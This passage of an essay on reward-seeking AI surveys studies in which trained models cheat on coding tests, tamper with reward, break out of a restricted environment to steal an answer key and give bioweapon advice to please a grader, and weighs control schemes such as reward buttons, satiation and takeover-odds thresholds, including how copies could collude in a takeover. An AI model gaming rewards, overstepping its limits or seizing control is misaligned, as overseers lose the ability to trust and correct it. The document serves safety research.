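To test their method on models with known training goals, Højmark and colleagues trained three copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model: one to please the grader, one the user and one the leadership. On the short Python exercises, the method correctly identified whom each copy was trained to please. On three other sets of tasks, it wrongly showed the copy trained to please the user leaning slightly toward the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training of that copy, partly because the original gpt-oss-120b already leaned toward the grader.

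They also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on coding tasks. On the short exercises, the average gap in the grader's favor on one style feature rose from 33 to 86 points for gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5, another open-weight model. Redwood had independently got the impression that gpt-oss-120b had learned to seek reward more strongly. None of the documents mentioned the cheats these models had learned, so the change suggests a general interest in the grader and not just a few tricks.

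The main limitation is that the trend comes from one training run of one family of models. The tasks were mostly short, and the versions of o3 had no safety training. Each figure also comes from a single copy of a model. When the researchers repeated one setting five times on a smaller model, the final rates varied by only four points, but the five sets of documents overlapped heavily.

At least one attempt to reproduce the finding in another model has failed. For a course project, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) applied the method to Olmo 3, whose developers have published versions from before and after its reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the answers. The failure may mean that the amount or type of training matters, which would fit the arguments about variety. But Højmark and colleagues needed many revisions to get reliable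 results, and they warned that a null result on a new model could simply reflect a poor setup. The Olmo result is therefore a reason not to assume that all reinforcement learning has this effect, but it is weak evidence that o3 was unusual.

### A model that cheats only when somebody is grading

In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) studied how a large amount of rewarded cheating affects a more capable model. They trained a model the size of Anthropic's Opus on 80 real training environments that they knew were vulnerable to cheating. They consider this a plausible proxy for an ordinary training run at a company that made little effort to prevent cheating.

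In simulations, the resulting model, called Hacker-Opus, was willing to tamper with its own reward function. It also broke out of its restricted environment to steal an answer key, attacking outside companies' systems that it had described as real. To satisfy a grader, it gave advice on making biological weapons. The version it was trained from never carried out an unauthorized attack in these tests, so the cheating in training is a likely cause.

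Hacker-Opus exploited flawed scores and was willing to tamper with the scoring, and its written reasoning showed a strong desire for a high score or the grader's approval. Of the models in these experiments, it comes closest to wanting reward. But it wanted reward for the current task. Qi and colleagues found no evidence that it sought reward beyond the current episode, tried to preserve itself or sabotaged research.

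Hacker-Opus also looked aligned in tests with no clear grader. According to *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, Astral Codex Ten's commentary on the study, it refused to help an ordinary user with a terrorist plot or to escape onto the internet. It would do such things if researchers told it that it was being graded and made a grader clearly visible.

*Reward hacking without egregious misalignment* reports the same pattern in gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 after training on a varied set of vulnerable coding environments. Both models sought reward more often and cheated in unfamiliar environments, but showed essentially no bad behavior where there was no reward to guess at. The misbehavior spread much further in MacDiarmid and colleagues' study. Their model had first learned from documents about cheating, which may explain part of the difference, but nobody has established this.

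A model that misbehaves only when it sees a grader may want reward everywhere and have no reason to misbehave when no reward is available. Or it may have a separate way of acting on graded tasks, as an athlete may be ruthless on the field and considerate at home. Astral Codex Ten favors something like the second explanation. It also discusses the pseudonymous writer Nostalgebraist's theory that habits such as an annoying writing style carry over from graded tasks to ordinary use, but goal-directed cheating does not.

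The advice on biological weapons slightly favors the first view, because it is very different from cheating on a coding test. But it also came in response to a grader. The two views may make similar predictions until a model starts to treat ordinary work as graded, which could easily happen if companies score their models' work in deployment.

### Reward for its own sake

Højmark and colleagues' measure can't distinguish wanting approval for its own sake from wanting it as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification. Reading a model's written reasoning doesn't help much either. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a model that responded to almost any mention of reward with long speculation about the task's real purpose. It reasoned about what its testers wanted it to think they wanted, and continued through several such levels until the text could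 support nearly any interpretation.

A model might also want something close to reward rather than reward itself. Redwood Research describes current models' cheating as still somewhat incoherent, but increasingly like what a model would do if it wanted to perform well in training and tests. A model could care about passing whatever checks it can see, or about being selected for deployment. Redwood Research considers such motives at least as plausible as a desire for reward.

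An experiment could distinguish these motives by convincing a model that a high score would no longer affect anything else. A model that valued the score itself would still try to raise it, while one that wanted approval as protection would have no reason to. But a model that reasons this much about its testers may not believe them.

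## Is a reward-seeking AI safer than one with other unintended goals?

A desire for reward gives a capable, far-sighted agent a reason to seize control, but so do many other unintended goals, and developers can at least provide reward. They can give an AI the high score it wants on a contract summary, but they can't fill the galaxy with paperclips for an AI that wants that. So a developer who doubts that full alignment is achievable might prefer a reward-seeker to an AI with other unintended goals, and might even try to build one on purpose.

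### A button on the wall

Steven Byrnes's *Reward button alignment* (2025) examines a simple version of that plan. The developers connect the reward function to a physical button, so the AI gets a reward whenever somebody presses it. They promise to press the button if, for example, the AI writes a working app or improves a solar cell design. Byrnes compares the button to an addictive drug.

He considers inner alignment hard in general but thinks this goal would be easy to instill, at least in the brain-like systems he studies. The learning algorithm can easily pick out a button press as the thing to value because the press is conspicuous and comes immediately before every reward, whereas an abstract goal such as being helpful has no such marker.

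Byrnes's recipe starts with an AI that already understands the world well. The developers turn off other sources of reward, such as curiosity, or make them too weak to compete with the button. They show the AI the button on video and press it a few times, because the AI has to experience the reward to start wanting it, just as a person has to take a drug to become addicted. They keep their promises so the AI learns to trust them. A few presses should be enough because the AI can use what it already knows to plan how to get more reward. The game-playing program AlphaZero needed millions of rewards to get good at Go, but a person who has eaten one delicious meal at a restaurant can book a table and work out which bus to take back there.

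One commenter objected that human addicts often want to stop wanting the drug, or look for a better one. Byrnes replied that people want to quit because they have other drives, which the developers would have turned off in the AI. He said an AI that looked for other red buttons would find that they brought no reward and lose interest. That answer assumes the AI keeps learning after the developers deploy it. Another commenter wondered whether, once the AI could reflect on its values, it would also value things it had used only to predict button presses, such as knowledge or resources.

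Byrnes thinks his argument and Alex Turner's are both correct, though they seem to conflict because Turner's trash-collecting robot had no interest in its own button. Turner denied that every agent must come to want its button pressed, while Byrnes claims only that developers can deliberately produce an agent that does.

Wanting somebody to press the button also differs slightly from wanting reward, just as wanting to eat differs from wanting the brain signal that eating produces. In the office example, the goal would be the overseer's keystroke, not the number in the terminal's memory. An assistant with this goal might leave the memory alone, but it would still have a reason to control the overseer.

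### What the button could buy

Suppose a developer gives the AI a bank account with $100,000 in it and promises to press the button after withdrawing $1 billion from that account. The developer will wait a year between the withdrawal and the press, to check for lawbreaking or other trickery that might take time to surface. The developer needs competent lawyers and accountants but, as Byrnes points out, no special skill at supervising AI.

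The deal works only while the AI can't brainwash the developer or steal the button. Byrnes admits that an AI able to make a billion dollars on its own could probably do those things too, unless people had taken precautions, so a smaller project may be more realistic.

A more valuable use of the reward button would be to get the AI to write a better plan for aligning AI. The button would then only have to work until that plan was ready. But experts disagree about what a good alignment plan looks like, so the AI could be rewarded for a plan that is convincing but wrong. It might also find that seizing the button is easier than solving alignment.

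Developers could try to catch bad plans by having one copy of the AI write a plan and another argue against it, then rewarding whichever copy was more convincing. Byrnes finds this idea more interesting than he used to, but still expects it to fail. The two copies, like Cohen's reward-seeking guards, would have a reason to cooperate in seizing the reward buttons.

Byrnes calls reward button alignment "a terrible plan" because it ends in disaster once the AI can seize the button, although he can't say exactly what the AI would do next. It might force people to press the button, drug them to make them want to press it, or build a robot to do it. It would probably want to get rid of most or all humans, because they could interfere with the button. Hiding the button wouldn't solve this. An AI that found sending a good email satisfying in itself would have no button to seize, but Byrnes expects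 that it would still want to copy itself onto the internet and gain power there.

One commenter saw more merit in the general idea, because training AIs to seek reward might make them less likely to scheme for long-term aims, especially if developers also kept them focused on the current episode. The case for reward-seeking therefore depends on how much worse such scheming would be than reward-seeking itself.

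### Reward-seekers and schemers

A schemer is a model that behaves well in training to gain power later. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research compares schemers with fitness-seekers, which are AIs that want reward or something close to it, such as being reinforced or deployed. The schemer in Mallen's comparison has one long-term goal that eventually requires disempowering humanity.

A reward-seeker is much easier to satisfy than a schemer. The developer can give it what it wants by typing in a reward of 1, whereas a schemer may want as many resources as it can get. *Making deals with early schemers* warns that a powerful schemer would ignore a modest offer and try to take over. An offer it would accept might have to include a substantial share of control over the future.

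Copies of a reward-seeker also have less reason to help one another than copies of a schemer do. Copies of a schemer that wants paperclips share a goal, whereas each copy of the office assistant wants a high score for itself. Mallen expects one copy of the assistant to report another if that would raise its own score. A reward-seeker that cares only about the current task also has no obvious reason to sabotage the safety of future models, which a schemer might do years before it could take power itself.

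Finally, a reward-seeker tends to reveal itself early, since an agent that cares only about the current episode has no reason to wait. Developers could use this in what Mallen calls an honest test, where they put the AI in an isolated container, truthfully tell it that it controls its own weights and training process, and see what it does. In theory, a reward-seeker would set its reward to the maximum, even if it knows the developers will then refuse to deploy it, while a schemer would leave the reward alone and wait.

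The test works only if the AI believes the test is honest. The AI may suspect that the developers will interrupt it as soon as it reaches for the reward, and then train it not to do so. If they do train against the results, the AI may learn to distrust tests that are presented as honest.

Some fitness-seekers are harder to spot. A deployment influence-seeker, as Redwood Research calls it, aims to be the model that does the work after deployment, and will give up reward if necessary. Its goals usually extend over the deployment rather than the next few decades, so it isn't a typical schemer, but it has the same reason to hide them.

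| | Reward-seeker | Deployment influence-seeker | Schemer |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it wants | A high score for the current episode | To do the work in deployment | A long-term outcome that requires power |
| Can developers satisfy it cheaply? | Usually | Not if it wants the most important work | No |
| Do its copies share a goal? | No | Mostly not, but they may cover for each other | Yes |
| Would an honest test expose it? | Yes, if it believes the test | Probably not | Probably not |

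Developers could accidentally turn a reward-seeker into one of the other two. Punishing the office assistant for editing its terminal may teach it only to avoid getting caught, as Byrnes argued, or may select a version that cares about passing inspections. Mallen thinks competition would make this hard to avoid. A company that keeps finding misalignment can deploy the model anyway, train harder against the warning signs, or fall behind its rivals. Early warning therefore helps only if the company is willing to act on it.

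Mallen gives one reason why training might favor reward-seekers over schemers. A schemer needs extra reasoning to remind itself that it seeks reward only to serve its long-term goal. If this reasoning never changes what the model does in training, it may disappear and leave only the desire for reward. But the reasoning might be useful to a model that has to pass inspections as well as earn reward.

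Real systems are also likely to have mixed motives. A reward-seeker with a slight interest in long-term power would probably still take the maximum reward in an honest test, because the immediate gain outweighs that interest. But it might also sabotage the safety of later models whenever doing so would barely reduce its reward. An honest test could therefore identify a reward-seeker but miss the more dangerous part of its motivation.

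It is unclear whether seeking reward makes a model harder to correct through further training. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking*, a July 2026 list from researchers behind the experiments on o3, includes this question. Its strongest case for concern is about models that please their overseers now to accomplish something else later. That description fits a schemer better than a model that seeks reward for its own sake.

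### Work that only looks good

A reward-seeker can do serious harm without tampering with its reward channel. Redwood Research considers poor safety research perhaps the biggest drawback of reward-seekers. These systems try to do well only where somebody might check their work, and safety research is hard to check. Mallen calls the result "Potemkin work", after the fake villages with impressive facades.

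Reward-seeking would harm research on making AI more capable less than it would harm safety research, because developers can run an experiment and see whether a benchmark score improves. A company could therefore use reward-seekers to build stronger systems quickly while its safety research only appeared to keep up. It might then trust those systems because of arguments that nobody had properly tested.

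The harm from an AI's sloppiness depends on who does the safety work. If a company relies on AI to do it, Mallen thinks sloppy work is clearly catastrophic. If people expect to do it themselves during a slowdown, less useful AIs might give them more time. Reward-seekers are also easy to redirect. An AI that trusts its developers may start working toward a new scoring rule as soon as they describe it, with little or no further training, but the rule still has to measure good research.

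### Goals that spread

Some copies of a reward-seeker might also acquire more ambitious goals after deployment. This could happen by chance, or because somebody gives one copy a very ambitious task. It could also happen when a copy recognizes that nobody is training it and starts to reconsider its goals, because "get a high reward" no longer has a clear meaning.

One ambitious copy could then influence others through shared memory files, messages or code. Mallen expects long-term goals to have an advantage here, because a copy with such a goal benefits from recruiting others to it, while a copy that wants a high score today has little reason to make other copies want theirs. The essay cites a period when the chatbot Grok often called itself "MechaHitler" on X as an example of an odd trait spreading. That episode supports the idea that traits can spread between conversations, but it didn't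 involve a reward-seeker's goals changing.

If Mallen is right, testing a model before deployment can't show that it will remain a reward-seeker. A company might correctly conclude that its model has modest, selfish goals and still face a coordinated group of ambitious copies a few months later.

A takeover wouldn't require all the copies to change their goals, either. Outsiders could bribe a reward-seeker with promises of reward, and so could one of its copies. An ambitious copy could promise the others a perfect score if they helped it take over, and they would have good reason to believe the promise, because keeping it would take almost no resources. So the lack of a shared goal would be much less of an obstacle to a takeover.

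### Giving it what it wants

Developers could try to make such an offer less attractive by satisfying the AI's preferences first. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* proposes giving an AI nearly everything it wants that takes few resources to provide, as long as developers don't catch it undermining their control. Mallen compares this to feeding people. Hunger isn't a moral motive, and nearly anyone might lie or steal if that were the only way to eat, but someone with enough food can have this motive and still be a good person.

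In the office, the overseer would type a reward very close to 1 after every task, whatever the quality of the summary, and add a small bonus for good work. The assistant would lose the reward only if the overseer caught it doing something subversive. With its reward already so high, it would have little to gain from taking over the keyboard.

An AI might instead want an actual training update based on a reward of 1. Developers could calculate this update without applying it to the deployed model. According to the notes in the Effective Altruism Forum version of *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences*, doing this for every output would add about 70% to the cost of running the model. This approach would satisfy only an AI that didn't care whether anyone used the updated weights.

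To find the right payment, developers would offer the AI a real choice between a guaranteed payment and a 99% chance of whatever cheap thing it wants most. They would look for a payment that makes the AI roughly indifferent. If it prefers the gamble whatever they offer, they can pay it with a lottery instead. For an AI that behaves cooperatively, the chance of getting the full payment would be

p = u + (1 − u) × task score

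where u is the guaranteed part, say 0.99, and the task score runs from 0 to 1. A summary that scores 0.7 would earn a 99.7% chance of the full payment, and a worthless one would still earn 99%. An AI caught trying to subvert control would get nothing. So cheating on the task could gain it at most one percentage point.

Mallen tried a version of this choice on Claude Opus 4.6. The guaranteed option was a $50 donation to charity, plus $5 for a good answer to a question about the Stamp Act. In one trial the model took the donation, but Mallen had accidentally made that option at least as good as the other. In the corrected trial it declined to choose and denied having hidden preferences of this kind. The trials reveal little, because the model may have had no such preferences or may have judged that admitting to them would look bad.

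The larger hope is that a satisfied AI would do better safety research because it would no longer need to impress anyone. That works only if it has some other motive to help. Mallen imagines an AI with 90% desires that are easy to satisfy and 10% ambitious, misaligned ones. Once the easy desires were satisfied, the ambitious ones would guide its behavior, although it would still be afraid of losing its reward. Satiation could also make an AI lazy. Developers could train it to try harder, but it might then be less easily satisfied.

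### Building in a desire for score

Ordinary cheating may be too reflexive for satiation to stop. A model that has learned to exit a program early whenever a test fails might do so even when it already has a perfect score. In Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation*, Anders Woodruff and Mallen therefore suggest instilling a controlled desire for score before reinforcement learning begins. When training accidentally rewarded cheating, it could then strengthen this relatively harmless motive, much as a dam's spillway gives excess water a safe way out.

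The AI would want a score the way a student wants a good grade, regardless of how it is recorded. If the developer says that every answer will receive a 1, the AI should be satisfied without checking a database. It would gain nothing by editing the terminal's memory. But it might still care who sets the scoring rule, and the researchers worry that a strong desire for score could displace better motives during training.

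*Early-stage empirical work on "spillway motivations"* (2026) describes a small test with Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model. The researchers gave the model coding problems with one faulty test that a correct program always failed. They first trained it on documents about a fictional AI that wanted a high score, then on 200 examples in which this AI cheated because it had not been promised one, and finally with reinforcement learning that rewarded cheating.

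With the 200 examples, the model cheated about 10% of the time when the prompt promised it a perfect score. Without them, it cheated about 100% of the time. Under inoculation prompting, the earlier remedy of telling a model during training that cheating is acceptable, the best general prompt left cheating at about 50%. A prompt that described the exact cheat reduced cheating to about 0%, but developers who knew the cheat in advance could usually filter it out instead.

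The comparison is biased toward the spillway method because the models trained with inoculation prompts got no preparatory training. The test also had only ten problems, and the 200 examples used the same kind of cheat that the model later had a chance to use. Without a promised score, the model cheated even on simple tasks it could have solved honestly, which suggests it had not fully learned the intended motive. Still, a promise in the prompt stopped most of the cheating, even though training had strongly rewarded it. It is much harder to know whether a promise could also restrain a model that had a chance to take power.

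### Tokens that the AI cannot forge

The philosopher Nick Bostrom described a similar bargain in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, in a passage that Byrnes reprints. The reward would be a stream of secret number sequences, generated before the AI existed and built into its motivation system. The AI couldn't produce the sequences by tampering with its own memory. People would store them securely, hand them out at a steady rate, and destroy them if the AI tried to seize them.

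Bostrom's AI has a limit on how much it can want. The first token gives it 99% of the greatest possible utility, the second gives it 99% of what remains, and so on. After n tokens its utility is

1 − 0.01ⁿ

Suppose the AI believes that any defection has at least a 2% risk of forfeiting the next token, while cooperation has less than a 1% risk. The next token alone then makes cooperation worth more than 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9801. If a failed rebellion ends the supply of tokens, rebellion is worth at most 0.98 × 1 = 0.98, even if success would bring every token at once. The AI therefore narrowly prefers to cooperate.

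The AI's reason to cooperate comes mostly from the steep discount. If 10,000 equally valuable tokens were available, and a cooperative AI had a 1% risk of losing the whole supply at each one, it could expect about 99 tokens. It would then do better to rebel if it had more than a 1% chance of success. With Bostrom's discount and the same risk, it would need about a 99% chance of success for rebellion to be the better choice.

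Bostrom saw that the AI might not trust people to deliver the reward. They might change their minds, demand more, or become unable to deliver, and these risks together might exceed the risk of rebelling. The scheme also assumes that people can tell whether the AI has served their interests. Byrnes adds that nobody knows how to give an AI a chosen utility function, so some details of the scheme wouldn't work. He thinks his own training method could make the basic idea work, but he considers the tokens only marginally better than a button on the wall, even if several people had to agree before releasing a token.

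### How sure the agent has to be

The earlier calculation of when seizing control pays better than cooperating gives a way to compare these bargains. There, an agent that cared about 10,000 steps would seize control if its chance of success was above about 9%, and paying it the full 1 per step barely changed this. But if people also reduce the chance of shutdown to one in a million per step, the threshold becomes

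(1 − 0.999999^10,000) / (0.000001 × 10,000) ≈ 0.995

Mallen gives a similar limit for satiation. If cooperating would get the AI 99% of what it could get by taking over, it should attempt a takeover only if its chance of success is above 0.99 times its confidence that the developers will deliver the promised reward.

| Arrangement | Chance of success above which seizure is better |
|---|---|
| 0.9 per step, 1-in-1,000 risk of shutdown | 0.09 |
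| 1 per step, 1-in-1,000 risk of shutdown | 0.10 |
| 1 per step, 1-in-1,000,000 risk of shutdown | 0.995 |
| Bostrom's tokens, 1% risk at each token | About 0.99 |
| Satiation at 0.99, 90% confidence in payment | 0.89 |
| Satiation at 0.99, 50% confidence in payment | 0.50 |

With these improvements, an agent that would have gambled on a 10% chance of winning might keep working even if it thought its chance was 90%. But a threshold of 0.995 requires the agent to believe that people have given up nearly all use of the off switch. The threshold also falls as the agent looks further ahead, to about 0.63 over a million steps with the same tiny risk of shutdown. An agent that wants only the score for its current task avoids both problems, since people can give it that score and then switch it off.

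Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) reaches a more general version of this condition. Its example is an AI with a 50% chance of taking over the universe and only 51% confidence that people will pay what they promise. If the AI values each additional dollar much less than the last, an offer of about $394 can be enough to keep it cooperative. An AI with the same chance of success that valued each additional unit of resources as much as the last would want more than half the universe to cooperate, even if it trusted people completely. An AI whose desire for reward has a low ceiling is more like the first AI, which a small offer can satisfy.

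Both kinds of AI would still rebel if they were sure enough of winning. Forethought concedes that a deal works only while the AI considers payment more likely than a successful rebellion. An agent that is 99.9% sure of success prefers to seize control under every arrangement in the table. Developers could raise the confidence an AI would need before rebelling, but that threshold stays below 1 as long as cooperation carries any risk. Woodruff argues that a model driven mainly by reward has a reason not to attempt a takeover, because the attempt would endanger its reward. That reason disappears if the agent thinks leaving people in charge would endanger its reward more.

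Reward-seeking and satiation therefore only delay the danger. They make the agent harder to tempt, but it still holds back because it doubts it would win, and more capable agents will have less doubt. An assistant that cared about good summaries would have no use for the keyboard even if it were certain of success. The delay could also end early if the reward-seeking agent overestimates its chances, which Mallen considers plausible because current AIs often attempt problems too ambitious for them.

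Mallen accepts this limit and claims only a "wider window of relative safety". In *Controlling the options AIs can pursue*, Carlsmith is also more hopeful about rewarding AIs whose motives are short-term or easy to satisfy, but considers such methods most promising before AI becomes superintelligent. *Superintelligence 13*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book, compares limiting what an AI can do with slowing down AI research. Such limits may help while people look for a better solution, and a restrained AI might even help reach a more stable situation.

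A delay could be very valuable if people used it to learn how to align the next generation of systems. Forethought suggests paying AIs that are still unsure of winning to reveal their misalignment or do safety research. A reward-seeker is a reasonable candidate for revealing its misalignment, since it has little reason to hide it once the developers have paid. It is a much worse candidate for safety research, unless satiation really does free it to care about more than its score.
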